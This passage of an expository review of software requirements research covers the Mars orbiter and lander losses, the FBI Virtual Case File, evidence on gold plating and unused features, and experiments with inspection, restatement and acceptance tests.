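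Some real data supports a steep rise in the cost of fixing defects later in a project. Toshiba engineers told a workshop that fixing a defect after delivery cost 137 times as much as fixing it early, and IBM engineers gave a figure of 117, though neither group shared its data. But NASA's Johnson Space Center found that certain non-critical defects took 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours late in it.

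For their own test, Menzies and colleagues used 171 projects from between 2006 and 2014. The developers kept detailed time logs and noted for each defect the phase in which they had introduced it and the phase in which they removed it. Menzies and colleagues took the total time that a team spent on a removal task, such as an inspection or a test, and divided it by the number of defects found. These are their results, in minutes per defect, for defects that developers had introduced while working on the requirements:

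| Phase in which the team removed the defect | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 13 | 42 |
| Design inspection | 9 | 38 |
| Code inspection | 13 | 45 |
| Unit test | 10 | 40 |
| Integration test | 33 | 95 |
| System test | 24 | 126 |

The times in the last two rows go up by a factor of two or three, but the differences were not statistically significant. Across all the phases, Menzies and colleagues found no increase close to a factor of 100 and only one that was significant, in which defects from the planning phase took three times as long to fix in unit testing as in a requirements review.

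The median project had six people and lasted 61 days, so the fair comparison is with Boehm's curve for small projects, which was already fairly flat. All the teams also used the Team Software Process, a method built around frequent reviews and careful record-keeping. Two of the researchers disclose that they worked for the institute that developed it. Menzies and colleagues make no claim about teams that work differently, and suggest that the effect may still occur in very large systems.

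A bigger problem, at least for misread requirements, is that the data stops at delivery. The table has no row for acceptance testing because the researchers left out any combination of phases with fewer than 30 defects. Acceptance testing is often the client's first chance to see whether the developers understood the request, and until then nobody will log a misreading that the whole team shares. Menzies and colleagues reasonably answer that the older studies found steep increases well before delivery, which should have shown up here too. That counts against the famous curve as a general law, but we can learn little from it about what happens when the shop owner discovers in month three that he and the developer meant different things by "late".

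So multiplying a defect count by 100 is not a sound way to estimate the savings from better requirements. An early check can still be worthwhile, because the owner can correct a wrong idea in one sentence before the developer has spent three weeks building it.

### Mars Climate Orbiter

Accident reports describe the consequences of defects, which project logs leave out. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, and its Mishap Investigation Board reported on the loss that November. A ground program called Small Forces calculated the effect of the spacecraft's thruster firings and wrote the results to a file for the navigators. The interface specification required newton-seconds, a metric unit, but the program used pound-force seconds, so the navigators' model underestimated each firing by a factor of 4.45. The errors were small, but they added up over nine months, and the orbiter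 passed about 57 km above Mars instead of the planned 226 km.

The requirement was explicit, clear and unchanged, which rules out most of the five faults from the shop. Misreading is the closest, but the Board's findings do not show whether a programmer misunderstood the specification or never looked at it, which would be an oversight rather than a misreading.

Either way, ordinary verification could have caught the error. An engineer could have calculated one thruster firing by hand and compared the result with the file. The Board found that nobody appeared to have tested this software from end to end against its specification. The navigators noticed that the numbers looked wrong, but they raised this informally and the project never properly followed up.

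### Mars Polar Lander

Ten weeks later, NASA also lost the Mars Polar Lander. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory could only name a most probable cause in its March 2000 report. Each of the three legs had a sensor that was supposed to signal touchdown so that the software could shut off the engines. Tests had shown that the jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the ground, could also trigger the sensors briefly.

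As a safeguard, the system requirements prohibited the software from using the sensor data until the lander was 12 metres above the surface. When engineers derived the software requirements, they kept the instruction to read the sensors but left out that condition. The program stored the false signal from the legs, started to act on sensor data at about 40 metres and, in all likelihood, switched off the engines at that height.

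For the programmers, this requirement was unstated, although the system requirements one level up included it. Those requirements did not explain what the 12-metre rule was for, so a reader had no particular reason to think it important. The case is also a real version of Jackson's example of the aeroplane with the still wheels. The software relied on a false domain property, that the sensors signal if and only if the lander is on the ground.

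Tracing every clause of the system requirements to a software requirement, and asking about any clause that had none, could have caught the omission. A realistic test could have caught it too. The team ran one with the legs unfolding, but the sensors were wired incorrectly, and the team did not repeat the test after correcting the wiring.

### The Virtual Case File

The FBI's Virtual Case File was an office system meant to replace paper and an outdated database for managing investigations. The bureau abandoned it in 2005, after spending $170 million. In an audit that February, the Justice Department's Inspector General listed "poorly defined and slowly evolving design requirements" among the causes, along with weak contracts, unrealistic schedules and constant changes of management.

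The project had started as a web interface for the existing database. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the FBI decided it needed a completely new system, and it kept changing its mind about the details. In the shop's terms, the main fault is a requirement that changes after work has begun, made worse by vague requirements at the start.

Acceptance tests based on the original requirements would have approved a product that the FBI no longer wanted. A better check would have been a fixed baseline, with a price and a new date for every later change and someone with the authority to refuse it. The FBI could also have had investigators try out small working parts, one after another. The Inspector General criticised the contract for lacking milestones and review points where the bureau would decide whether to continue.

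Even in this textbook case of unstable requirements, the contractor's errors were partly to blame. Goldstein (2005), in *Who Killed the Virtual Case File?*, reports that an arbitrator examined 59 disputed problems in the delivered software and attributed 19 to changes by the FBI and 40 to the contractor's errors. The count doesn't show who was mostly to blame, because one big change can do more damage than a dozen bugs.

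### Why famous failures mislead

All three cases became famous because they were expensive, public and easy to retell. Most misunderstandings are none of these. A client spots the problem in a demonstration, the developer spends an afternoon fixing it, and nobody writes a report. Gold plating hardly ever appears in accident reports, perhaps because an unwanted dashboard wastes money but doesn't cause an accident. Nancy Leveson, a software safety expert whom Luckhardt and colleagues quote, says that the serious problems with software have come from requirements, not coding errors. She may well be right, but her claim covers only serious problems. NASA's 55 incidents have the same limitation, because the agency picked them for their impact.

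Retelling also removes detail. The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter is now remembered as a units error, but the Board also listed eight contributing causes, including an understaffed navigation team and poor communication between groups. If any of several people had acted differently, the error might have been logged as an ordinary defect.

Investigators also begin with a loss and work backwards until they find a flaw, and almost any large project has flaws to find. Missions that go well don't get this kind of investigation. Lutz's data comes closest to filling this gap, because Voyager and Galileo both flew and sent back years of science. Engineers found more than 200 potentially dangerous errors in their software during testing, many of them from missing or misunderstood requirements, much like the one that probably destroyed the Mars Polar Lander.

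## Evidence on gold plating

Accident investigators rarely mention gold plating, and survey respondents disagree about its importance. Boehm's project managers ranked it among their top ten risks, but it missed the top ten in the 2014/15 NaPiRE survey. More direct evidence comes from experiments on why people hold on to features that nobody needs, and from logs that record which parts of a program ever run.

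### How it became a named mistake

Programmers complained about overbuilt software long before anyone measured it. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, described the "second-system effect". An architect designs his first system cautiously because he knows he is inexperienced, and saves the ideas he has no room for. He then puts them all into his second system. One of Brooks's examples from OS/360 was 26 bytes of permanently occupied memory for handling December 31 in leap years, which he would have left to the computer's operator. He recommended deciding in advance how much memory and running time each small function was worth, and treating that as a limit.

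Two decades later, Steve McConnell distinguished requirements gold-plating from developer gold-plating. In his entry on requirements gold-plating, quoted on Coding Horror, he complains about unnecessary demands for speed and about complex features that interest marketing and development more than users. *Software Development's Classic Mistakes 2008* (2010), a white paper from McConnell's company, Construx, attributes developer gold-plating to fascination with new technology and the wish to recreate a slick feature from someone else's product.

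Extreme Programming, a method from the late 1990s in which teams work in short cycles and the client picks the next feature, turned the warning into a slogan, "you aren't gonna need it". According to the programmer Martin Fowler, the slogan comes from a payroll project at Chrysler, where a team member kept listing things the system would soon have to do and Kent Beck, who created the method, answered each one with that phrase.

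The slogan is mainly a warning against planning too far ahead. Suppose the shop's developer makes her reminder program work in French because she is sure the shop will expand. She may be wrong, and even if she is right, she has to maintain the French version before any customer needs it. Fowler exempts work that makes code easier to change, because waiting only makes sense if the team can add the feature later with reasonable effort. Menzies and colleagues found that in small projects the effort needed to fix a problem rose little with delay, which gives the rule some support.

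### What the extras cost

According to Construx, an unneeded feature directly adds the work of designing, implementing, testing, documenting and supporting it. *Over-Requirement in Software Development* (Shmueli, Fink and Pliskin, 2012) lists eleven kinds of damage collected from the literature, including late launches, overspent budgets, more defects, code that is expensive to maintain, core features cut to make room for extras, and the loss of the entire company.

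The list is weaker evidence than it looks, because six of the eleven entries rely on the same two management researchers, Alex Coman and Boaz Ronen. Shmueli and colleagues also cite them for the claim that over-requirement affects at least 30% of features, but don't explain how Coman and Ronen arrived at that figure. The figure would in any case cover much more than developers' own ideas, since Coman and Ronen (2009) trace overspecification to the dealings between marketing and development. They say marketing staff often ask for too much on purpose because they are in a hurry and unsure what customers want.

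Practitioners seem to regard gold plating as common but fairly harmless. Of the 558 people who answered the Construx survey, 44% said requirements gold-plating happened often or almost always, and 35% said the same of developer gold-plating. But only 41% thought developer gold-plating had serious or catastrophic effects when it happened, the third-lowest share for any of the 42 mistakes. When Construx multiplied frequency by severity, requirements gold-plating ranked 24th and developer gold-plating 37th.

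Most of the respondents were developers or technical leads, who may be lenient about their own habits, although Construx found no significant differences between the answers of people in different roles. Construx recruited the respondents through its own mailing list and forum and McConnell's blog, so many of them probably already knew his views on gold plating.

### Why people keep features nobody needs

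Ofira Shmueli, Nava Pliskin and Lior Fink, of Ben-Gurion University in Israel, ran three experiments to see whether well-known psychological biases contribute to over-requirement.

In the 2012 experiment, 212 engineering students read about a planned remote-banking system and rated the importance of 16 features on a scale from 1 to 100. Each student then wrote a specification for the same feature, which the researchers had chosen because it was nice to have but unnecessary. Students had either ten or thirty minutes, and either detailed or brief instructions. Afterwards they rated the feature again.

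The average rating rose from 70.8 to 78.1 out of 100. Shmueli and colleagues attribute this to the IKEA effect, people's tendency to overvalue things they have made themselves. That may be right, but every student did the task, so the study can't show whether ratings would have risen without it. Someone who spends half an hour thinking about a feature may also discover real uses for it. And the students are unlikely to have considered the feature unnecessary, since they rated it about 71 on average before they started.

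The time limit and the type of instructions made a difference only in combination. Among students who didn't find the task challenging, those with thirty minutes and brief instructions raised their ratings by about 20 points on average, while those with thirty minutes and detailed instructions lowered theirs by 6. The pattern was statistically significant, though each of these two averages has a standard error of about six points. The researchers suggest that people get attached to a task that is hard enough to be interesting but not too hard to finish.

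The second experiment dealt with the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take even when similar tasks have overrun before. Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2013), in *The Planning Fallacy as an Explanation for Over-Requirement in Software Development*, gave 75 students a list of 16 features for software that would make a robot build three towers out of blocks. Two course instructors had independently judged five of the features unnecessary. On average, about seven of ten other students who looked at the list agreed that each of the five was unnecessary.

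The researchers told half of the 75 students that they were developers on the project and the other half that they were consultants. All of them estimated how long each feature would take to develop. Half of each group also saw how long similar features had taken in the past, a total of 43.5 hours. The students learned that the project would last 18 hours only after making their estimates, and then chose which features to include.

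| Group | Average estimate for all 16 features | Features chosen | Unneeded features chosen (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers without past times | 17.7 hours | 13.3 | 3.6 |
| Consultants without past times | 17.8 hours | 10.8 | 1.5 |
| Developers with past times | 25.4 hours | 11.2 | 2.4 |
| Consultants with past times | 31.0 hours | 8.4 | 1.1 |

Students with lower estimates tended to include more unneeded features. The correlation was -0.40, so the estimates account for about a sixth of the variation. The groups who had not seen the past times thought, on average, that the whole list would just about fit into 18 hours, in which case an unneeded feature would not have pushed out anything important. Nobody built the software, so the students' estimates were too low only in comparison with the times the researchers provided.

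The difference between the roles is more surprising. When students weren't given past times, developers and consultants made nearly identical estimates, but the developers chose more than twice as many unneeded features, so underestimation can't explain the gap. Averaged over the groups, calling a student a developer added about 1.7 unneeded features, and withholding the past times added about 0.8. Shmueli and colleagues suspect that students in the developer role felt the features were theirs.

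They examined this idea in a third experiment, which aimed to separate the effects of owning, designing and constructing a feature. The researchers randomly divided 86 students into eight groups, and 84 gave usable answers. They first reported the experiment in 2014 in *Behavioural Effects in Software Development*, and the full account is in Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink (2016), *The Dark Side of Emotional Involvement in Software Development*.

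The students first ranked nine features of a remote-banking system by importance. One was an itemised expense report, which the researchers considered unnecessary. The students then did three tasks, each on a single feature. In one, they took responsibility for the feature and wrote down a few thoughts about it. In another, they specified the feature's logic and screen layout. In the third, they put the scrambled lines of the feature's program outline in the right order. For each task, half of the students worked on the expense report and the other half on a plain display of account balances. The eight groups covered every combination. At the end, the students heard that management wanted to cut the project's scope, and ranked the nine features again.

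| Task | Rise of the expense report among students who did this task for it | Rise among students who did this task for the balance display |
|---|---|---|
| Taking responsibility | 0.75 places | 0.47 places |
| Specifying | 0.88 places | 0.35 places |
| Constructing | 0.66 places | 0.57 places |

The rises in the middle column were statistically significant and those on the right were not, which Shmueli and colleagues count as support for all three effects. But they did not test whether the two columns differ, which is the comparison that matters. The gap between the columns is largest for specifying, at about half a place, and is less than a tenth of a place for constructing. The researchers also showed that the expense report rose more than the other eight features, but in a ranking one feature can rise only if others fall.

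The results for the individual groups, each with 10 to 12 students, are erratic. Students who only specified the expense report moved it up 1.4 places, while those who did all three tasks for it moved it up just 0.4. Students who did none of the tasks moved it down 0.3 places, as the theory predicts, but they had initially ranked it higher than any other group had, so they had less room to move it up. The researchers write that the report climbed from seventh place to fourth among students who had worked on it, but its average rank changed by less than one place.

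### From students to working developers

All the participants were students, and no session lasted much longer than an hour. Most students in the first two experiments had never developed software in industry, though most in the third had part-time jobs there. Shmueli and colleagues reply that experts have the same cognitive limits as students, which is plausible for biases this general. But developers at work are in a very different situation. A developer who has spent three weeks on a feature may be far more attached to it than a student after 18 minutes, or she may be very tired of it. She also has a manager and a budget to restrain her.

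A more basic problem is that none of the participants added anything. They judged features on a list the researchers had written, and in the robot experiment the customer had mentioned the listed features in early meetings. The experiments therefore measure how willing people are to keep unneeded features, which is evidence about over-requirement and only indirectly about gold plating. The shop's developer thought of the text messages herself, which might make her even fonder of them, but these experiments didn't test that.

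There also appear to be fewer experiments than publications. *Explaining over-requirement in software development projects* (2015) appears to be the journal version of the 2012 experiment, and *Can the outside-view approach improve planning decisions in software development projects?* (Shmueli, Pliskin and Fink, 2016) appears to be the journal version of the 2013 one. That leaves three experiments, all by the same team. Marzi (2022) notes in *On the nature of Over Featuring in the New Product Development process* that scholars and practitioners have paid limited attention to the whole subject.

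The best practical advice comes from the robot experiment, because the differences between its groups were large and the researchers tested them directly. A team deciding what to leave out should look up how long similar features took and ask someone who isn't going to build them. Neither step fully prevents gold plating, since even the consultants who had seen the past times kept about one in five of the unneeded features.

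### How much software goes unused

The most popular figure in arguments about gold plating is that 45% of software features are never used. It comes from a keynote that Jim Johnson of the Standish Group gave at XP 2002, a conference on Extreme Programming. The agile trainer Mike Cohn has pointed out that Johnson's data covered only four applications, all for companies' internal use. Four applications are far too few to support a claim about software in general.

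Juergens, Feilkas and colleagues, from the Technical University of Munich and the reinsurance company Munich Re, measured feature use more carefully in *Feature Profiling for Evolving Systems* (2011). They monitored a damage-prediction system used by about 150 experts in ten countries. To detect when a feature was used, they looked for a piece of code that ran whenever that feature ran and at no other time. They found one for 76 of the 111 features they examined, and 53 of these pieces of code existed in all three versions of the software that ran during the study.

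Over five months, nobody used 15 of those 53 features, or 28%. The researchers had also asked a product manager and two maintainers how often they expected people to use each feature. All three were surprised that five of the 15 went unused, and at least one was surprised about another six. So the people in charge of the system had a poor idea of how people used it. Still, five months is a short time for an insurer. Juergens and colleagues mention balance sheets, which a company may produce once a year, and fail-over features, which take over when something breaks and ideally never run.

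*How Much Does Unused Code Matter for Maintenance?*, a follow-up study of the same system by Eder, Junker and colleagues, used more than two years of data. This time they counted methods, the small units that make up a program, and left out tests and some batch jobs. A quarter of the about 25,000 methods never ran.

They also measured how much work went into that unused code, and this is one of the few measurements of the extra maintenance that people attribute to gold plating. Only 7.6% of all changes to the system affected methods that never ran. The researchers discussed 27 of these cases with a developer. In nine, the code was unnecessary, and in another four, someone had since deleted or moved it. Eder and colleagues counted all 13 as wasted effort and concluded that 3.6% of maintenance was needless. With only the nine clear cases, it would be about 2.5%. They suspect that the share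 is higher elsewhere, because most of this system's maintainers had worked on it from the start and knew it well.

Later authors have made the result sound broader than it is. *Is Static Analysis Able to Identify Unnecessary Source Code?* (Haas, Niedermayr and colleagues, 2019) cites it as showing that users didn't touch a quarter of the features in industrial business applications, but Eder and colleagues counted methods rather than features, and they studied only one application. At the high end, Pendo, which sells software for tracking product use, says that people rarely or never use 80% of the features in the average product. That figure can't be compared with the others because it includes features that people use occasionally. Pendo also benefits from making the problem look big.

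### Unused and unrequested are different things

None of these figures measures gold plating, because a client may well have asked for a feature that nobody uses. If the shop owner orders a monthly report on the carriers and never opens it, a usage log will show the report as unused, even though the developer built what he wanted. Her unrequested dashboard is gold plating even if the log shows that he looks at it every morning.

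Features also fall out of use. Haas and colleagues say code becomes unnecessary when a team rewrites something and leaves the old version in place, or when the people who wanted a feature lose interest in it. In both cases, somebody may have needed the code when a developer wrote it.

The maintainers at Munich Re gave further reasons for working on code that never ran. Some of it handled errors that had not occurred, some was for testing, and some was there because other parts of the program required it. They also mentioned "code for future use", which the Extreme Programming slogan warns against, but someone could have requested even that.

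In a few cases, the code was unused because of a bug. One method was supposed to check data before it went into the database, but it was never called, so users could store inconsistent data. Deleting that method would have been a mistake because the system needed the check.

To measure gold plating, a researcher would have to find out whether anyone had requested each unused feature. The Munich studies did not include this check, and many companies probably lack the records for it.

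### When the requests themselves are too many

A case study from Lund University suggests that requested features can cause more trouble in a large company than anything developers add on their own. In *Are You Biting Off More Than You Can Chew?*, Bjarnason, Wnuk and Regnell (2012) studied overscoping, which means planning more than the available people can build. The company had about 5,000 employees and made embedded systems, the software inside devices. A major release took around two years and added 60 to 80 features.

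The researchers interviewed nine employees and then presented the results to six others, who filled in a questionnaire. Each of the six divided 100 points among the causes of overscoping. Of the 600 points, 275 went to the steady stream of requirements from many directions, 140 to an unclear vision of the overall goal, 80 to developers' lack of involvement in the early phases, and 60 to the lack of an overview of who was available.

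The second-place result, the unclear vision, is especially interesting because the researchers hadn't expected it. One of them had worked at the company, and they began the interviews with a list of five suspected causes. The interviewees brought up the unclear vision, which wasn't on that list. The high score for incoming requirements is easier to doubt, since the researchers already suspected that cause. Six people is also a very small sample, and their answers varied with their jobs. Two of the three who worked in the software unit blamed the unclear vision most, while the third put developers' lack of early involvement first.

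Interviewees described many of the problems that other authors attribute to gold plating. The company regularly dropped features after people had started work on them, which wasted effort and lowered morale. Products came out late or with poor quality. Customers sometimes asked for features that the company had already dropped for lack of time. The interviewees had seen these problems first-hand, but somebody had officially requested most of the features involved.

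Developers did contribute to the overscoping. The software unit kept its own roadmap, which included many requirements it had never agreed with the unit responsible for them. One interviewee admitted that their team had approved too much because "we really wanted that functionality". This fits the robot experiment, in which students in the developer role also chose too many features from somebody else's list. At the time, the company was switching to shorter planning cycles and a single list of priorities. Several employees told Bjarnason and colleagues that overscoping had become easier to manage but had not gone away.

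### In defence of unrequested work

Software would often be worse if developers built only what clients asked for. In the 1980s the quality researcher Noriaki Kano and his colleagues classified product features by how customers react to them. Customers rarely think to ask for features in two of the categories. They take some features for granted and notice them only when they are missing. Other features delight them, but they don't complain when these are missing, because they never expected them.

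The first kind is the unstated requirement. The shop owner forgot about the customers who had opted out of his mail. If the developer checks the opt-out list without being asked, she is doing what he would have wanted. The same is true of many of the safeguards that Lutz found missing from the spacecraft software, such as checks on whether incoming data made sense. A programmer who added them unasked would have prevented a dangerous error, but a strict ban on unrequested work would have stopped her.

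The case for features that merely please the client is weaker. Standish did praise the Hyatt reservation system for its extras. Eder and colleagues accept that speculative features may attract buyers to consumer software, but they see no value in unnecessary features when a company commissions software for its own use, because the company has no new customers to attract. Shmueli and colleagues cite research suggesting that extra functions can make a product less valuable to its users, so a client who likes an added dashboard at the first demonstration may later find it a nuisance.

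One earlier test for gold plating was whether removing an item would cause a requirement to fail. That works well for requirements somebody has already identified, but it misses needs nobody has mentioned. A more useful question is, "If we left this out, what would go wrong, for whom, and when?"

Without the opt-out check, people who have told the shop not to write to them would get an email the first time one of their orders was late. The check is probably an unstated requirement, so the developer should write it down and confirm it with the owner. Nothing would go wrong without the text messages, though some customers might like them. They are only a suggestion, which the developer can put to the owner before she builds anything. The French version would only be missed if the shop expanded to France, so it can wait until the owner plans to do that.

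A colleague should judge the answer to the question, preferably before the work starts, because a developer who has already built something can nearly always think of a harm that it prevents. The same applies to coding agents, which also build more than people ask for. The owner also needs to know what an extra will cost, because most people will accept one that seems to be free.

His answer does not always settle the matter. He may not know what the law says about customers who have opted out, and if the developer knows, she should tell him. Asking him about a small change, such as making an error message clearer, may also take longer than making it, so a sensible team will agree in advance on which changes are small enough to make without asking.

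## Trials of practices that catch misreadings among human developers

The shop's developer could have avoided most of her trouble by asking the owner one question, but she saw nothing to ask about. Most practices for catching misreadings are ways to make someone think of such a question. For instance, a colleague tries to write tests from the request, or the developer shows the owner a rough version and watches his reaction. Researchers have tried several of these practices since the early 1980s, usually on small projects and often with students. Most measured something closely related to misreadings, such as defects found in a document or questions answered correctly, and few counted the misreadings themselves.

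### Reading a document with a job to do

In an inspection, several people read a document separately and write down the defects they find. They usually then meet to combine their lists. Readers often get a checklist, or are told only to look for problems. In an experiment published in 1995, Adam Porter, Lawrence Votta and Victor Basili gave some readers narrower jobs. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for missing safety properties, and a third for ambiguous or missing information.

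Readers given a narrow job did about 35% better than the others and were no worse at noticing defects outside it. Checklists, which many companies use, were no better than no instructions. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, repeated the experiment with professional developers and got much the same results. But at least one independent replication found no advantage for the narrower jobs.

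Perspective-based reading takes the idea further by having each reader produce something. The reader playing the tester writes test cases for every requirement, the one playing the designer sketches a design, and the one playing the user drafts a manual. If a reader gets stuck, the document probably has a flaw. Basili, Green and colleagues tested this on software developers from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, with 12 in a 1994 pilot study and 14 in a second run in 1995 (*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*).

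On a Monday, the developers reviewed two requirements documents in their usual way. That Wednesday, they learned one of the three perspectives and used it to review two others. The researchers had planted defects in all four documents. Two described everyday systems, a cash machine (29 defects) and a parking garage (27), and two came from NASA's own flight software (15 each).

The researchers formed every possible hypothetical team of three, with one reader per perspective, and counted the defects that at least one member had found. To test whether the differences could be due to chance, they swapped readers between the two groups in every possible way and recalculated the gain each time. If the method made no difference, the gain from the real grouping should be typical of the gains from the swapped groupings.

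| Run and documents | Defects found, usual method | Defects found, perspectives | Rank of the real grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994, everyday systems | 44% | 53% | 61st of 924 |
| 1994, NASA software | 30% | 31% | 401st of 924 |
| 1995, everyday systems | 48% | 62% | 2nd of 3,003 |
| 1995, NASA software | 79% | 85% | 67th of 1,716 |

Both results from 1995 are statistically significant, and the one for the everyday systems is very unlikely to be luck. Whether the reading method caused the gain is less certain. Everybody used the new method second, so practice may have helped. The order of the documents is another possible cause. On Monday the developers read the NASA document first and the everyday one second, when they were getting tired, and on Wednesday they swapped the order. They were therefore fresher when they read the everyday documents with the new method, and most of the gain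 appeared in those documents. Basili and colleagues admit that this effect seems plausible. They had no control group, partly because they had promised all the volunteers training.

The paper is unusually frank about such problems throughout. According to The Shape of Code's *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (2015), it is probably the most widely cited paper on the subject, and one of the researchers still had the data to share some twenty years later.

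In the 1995 run, a single reader with a perspective found 32% of the defects in the everyday documents, compared with 25% for a reader using the usual method. Even with a perspective, then, a professional who had up to two hours to read about 16 pages missed about two thirds of the defects. Experience in the assigned role didn't help. Some experienced readers returned to their old habits, and one admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do."

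### The tester's questions and the late orders

The method would probably have helped in the shop. The tester's instructions include five questions to ask about each requirement, and one of the developer's colleagues could have asked them about "Send customers a reminder when their order is late."

One question is whether the colleague has all the information needed to write the test. He doesn't, because the test needs a date after which an order is late, and the shop's database holds both a promised shipping date and a promised delivery date. Another question is whether the developer might interpret the requirement differently. The colleague would almost certainly see this possibility after noticing the two dates. The third question, about values and units, would lead him to ask whether an order due on Friday is late at midnight or on Monday morning.

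The fourth question is whether some other requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result. If any part of the specification allows customers to opt out of mail, the colleague has found the conflict. If not, he has to rely on the last question, whether the requirement makes sense given what he knows about the business. A colleague who has worked in the shop may remember the opt-outs, but one who hasn't will miss them, as the developer did.

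The main limit of the experiment is that the researchers had to know about a defect to plant it. After the pilot study, they also made sure that the general description at the start of each document was entirely correct, so that readers had something to judge the detailed requirements by. In a real specification, the general description may be wrong too. Inspection should work well for vague requirements and for gaps that leave some trace in the document. It may also catch over-requirement, if a reader asks what a feature is for. But an inspector who understands a clear sentence correctly has no reason to suspect that the developer will misread it, and can't find gold plating that the developer hasn't thought of yet.

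Inspections also take time, and not everyone agrees that they are worth it. In *A Review of Software Inspections*, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) found universal agreement that inspections detect defects, but considered their economics uncertain. The meeting may be the easiest part to drop. Basili and colleagues cited earlier studies in which meetings had little effect on the number of defects detected, because the new defects readers found there did not make up for the ones they lost. They left the meeting out of their own experiment mainly for a different reason, which was that 12 readers would have made only four real teams, too few for a useful comparison.

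### When a second reader makes the same mistake

A second reader helps only if they are unlikely to make the same mistake as the first. If two people each independently misread one sentence in twenty, both will misread only one sentence in 400. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment that tested this kind of independence on whole programs.

Knight and Leveson gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked separately, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million inputs. The programs were very good, and six never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and on some inputs eight failed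 together.

The students had not copied from each other. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people got the same parts wrong, sometimes for different reasons. The experiment covered mistakes of every kind, so it doesn't show how often people share a misreading, but there is little reason to expect misreadings to be more independent than other errors. Two programmers who have both built warehouse software will probably both take "late" to mean unshipped, and the second one's agreement will make the first more confident. Reviewers miss Ribeiro and Berry's persistent ambiguities in the same way.

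Perspective-based reading is one attempt to make readers find different defects, and it is unclear how well it works. In the everyday documents, Basili and colleagues saw a number of defects that readers from only one perspective had found, but the perspectives overlapped much more in the NASA documents. Björn Regnell, Per Runeson and Thomas Thelin later tested 30 students in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (2000) and detected no difference between the defects found from different perspectives.

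A change of role may not be enough if the readers all know the same things. The shop would do better to show the request to the person who answers the phone, who knows what customers mean when they say their order is late. The same concern applies when one AI model checks another's reading of a request, particularly if they are copies of the same model.

### Explaining the request back

The client certainly knows something the developer doesn't, and restatement uses that knowledge directly. The developer writes down in her own words what she intends to build, the client corrects it, and they repeat this until he has no more corrections.

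Samuel Fricker and colleagues (2010) described a version for companies in *Handshaking with Implementation Proposals*. A product manager gives the development team the requirements, and the team replies with a proposal for how it would implement them. The manager checks whether the proposed product would meet the need. If it wouldn't, either the team has misunderstood or the requirement needs to change, and the two sides negotiate. Fricker and colleagues report that this worked in industrial projects, including some where the two sides had barely been communicating. These results are encouraging, but the researchers had no comparable projects without proposals, and people who agree to try a new way of communicating may already be more willing to communicate.

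The most detailed numbers come from a single project. *Specify First or Build First?*, by Kwan and Berry, describes how Lihua Ou specified WD-Pic, a drawing program she was building for Daniel Berry. Berry wanted the specification written as a user's manual. Ou planned to spend two of the project's ten months on it, but Berry, "as a stubborn customer", kept sending her back to revise it, and she spent nearly five months writing eleven versions. Some of the revisions were extensive, which Kwan and Berry take as a sign of large misunderstandings.

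By then Ou thought she could no longer meet the schedule. She had allowed four months for implementation and two for testing, but design and implementation together took 2.4 months and testing took 1.7, so she finished on time and also had an unplanned second version running on Windows.

A user's manual is a clever form of restatement because the developer has to describe what the client will see. But Berry is an unusual client. He is a professor who studies requirements, he had already used several earlier prototypes of the program, and he hardly changed his mind during the project. He also read eleven versions of the manual, which few shop owners would do. He helped write both the original report and the survey that retells it.

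Developers can also restate requirements in a stricter language than English. Kwan and Berry describe an experiment at British Aerospace in which two teams specified the same gateway for deciding whether to send messages along a secure or an insecure line. One team used the company's conventional methods. The other also wrote the security functions in VDM-SL, a mathematical notation in which it is hard to be vague.

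The second team sent the customer about 60 questions and the first about 40. Questions about data made up 31% of the second team's questions and 10% of the first's (roughly 19 and four). Questions about exceptional conditions, such as what the gateway should do when something goes wrong, made up 14% and 8%. Clients tend to forget these cases. The notation took about 25% more effort, though, and there was only one team of each kind. The result shows only that precise writing produces questions, because nobody recorded whether the extra questions prevented any faults.

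The shop doesn't need mathematics. The developer could have sent the owner three sentences:

"If an order hasn't left the warehouse by its promised shipping date, I'll email the customer once. Customers whose parcels are already with the carrier won't hear from us. I'll also add text messages and a page with a chart of late orders."

He might accept the first sentence, because it sounds like what he asked for. He would question the second, since it concerns the customers who keep phoning him. It is useful because it describes a case where the program does nothing, which clients rarely think about. The third lets him turn down the gold plating before it costs anything. He may still forget about the opt-outs, because the message doesn't mention them.

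The developer has to write the message in her own words. Suppose the owner wrote "delivery date" and she took it to mean the day the carrier collects the parcel. If she replied, "I'll email customers when the delivery date has passed," he would agree, and neither would notice that they meant different days. Her message also covers only what they agreed in week one. If the owner changes his mind in week three, she will only find out if she sends him another.

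### Acceptance tests as worked examples

An acceptance test can clarify a requirement as well as check it, because an example is often easier to understand than a rule. One well-known tool for this is Fit (Framework for Integrated Test). An analyst or client fills in a table in which each row is a case. Most columns hold inputs, and the last holds the result the program should produce. Programmers later write a small piece of code to connect the table to the program. Fit then runs every row and colours the results green or red.

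*Talking Tests* (Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues, 2007) looked only at whether such tables help people understand requirements before anyone runs the tables. The researchers gave 15 master's students in Trento six requirements for a library system, each with one question. Each student received three requirements as text alone and three as text plus a table. The students were split into two groups, and the requirements that came with tables for one group were text alone for the other. The researchers deliberately included ambiguities like those that had come up in a real student project.

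In one requirement, the system calculates a member's number by adding up the day, month and year of birth and subtracting the number of letters in the name. If somebody else already has that number, the system subtracts one more. The question was which number Tino D'amico, born on 5 April '93, would get. The answer is 1991 if the year counts as 1993, and 91 if it counts as 93. The text didn't specify which to use, but a table with a few members and their numbers would make it clear.

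The students gave 27 correct answers out of 45 with tables and eight without them, a large effect for such a small addition. They took about half a minute longer per question with tables (8 minutes 23 seconds against 7 minutes 48), which may well be chance. In *Using acceptance tests as a support for clarifying requirements*, Ricca, Torchiano and colleagues later reported two experiments, in Trento and Turin, with the same overall result of better understanding for no significant extra effort. The 2007 experiment appears to be one of the two.

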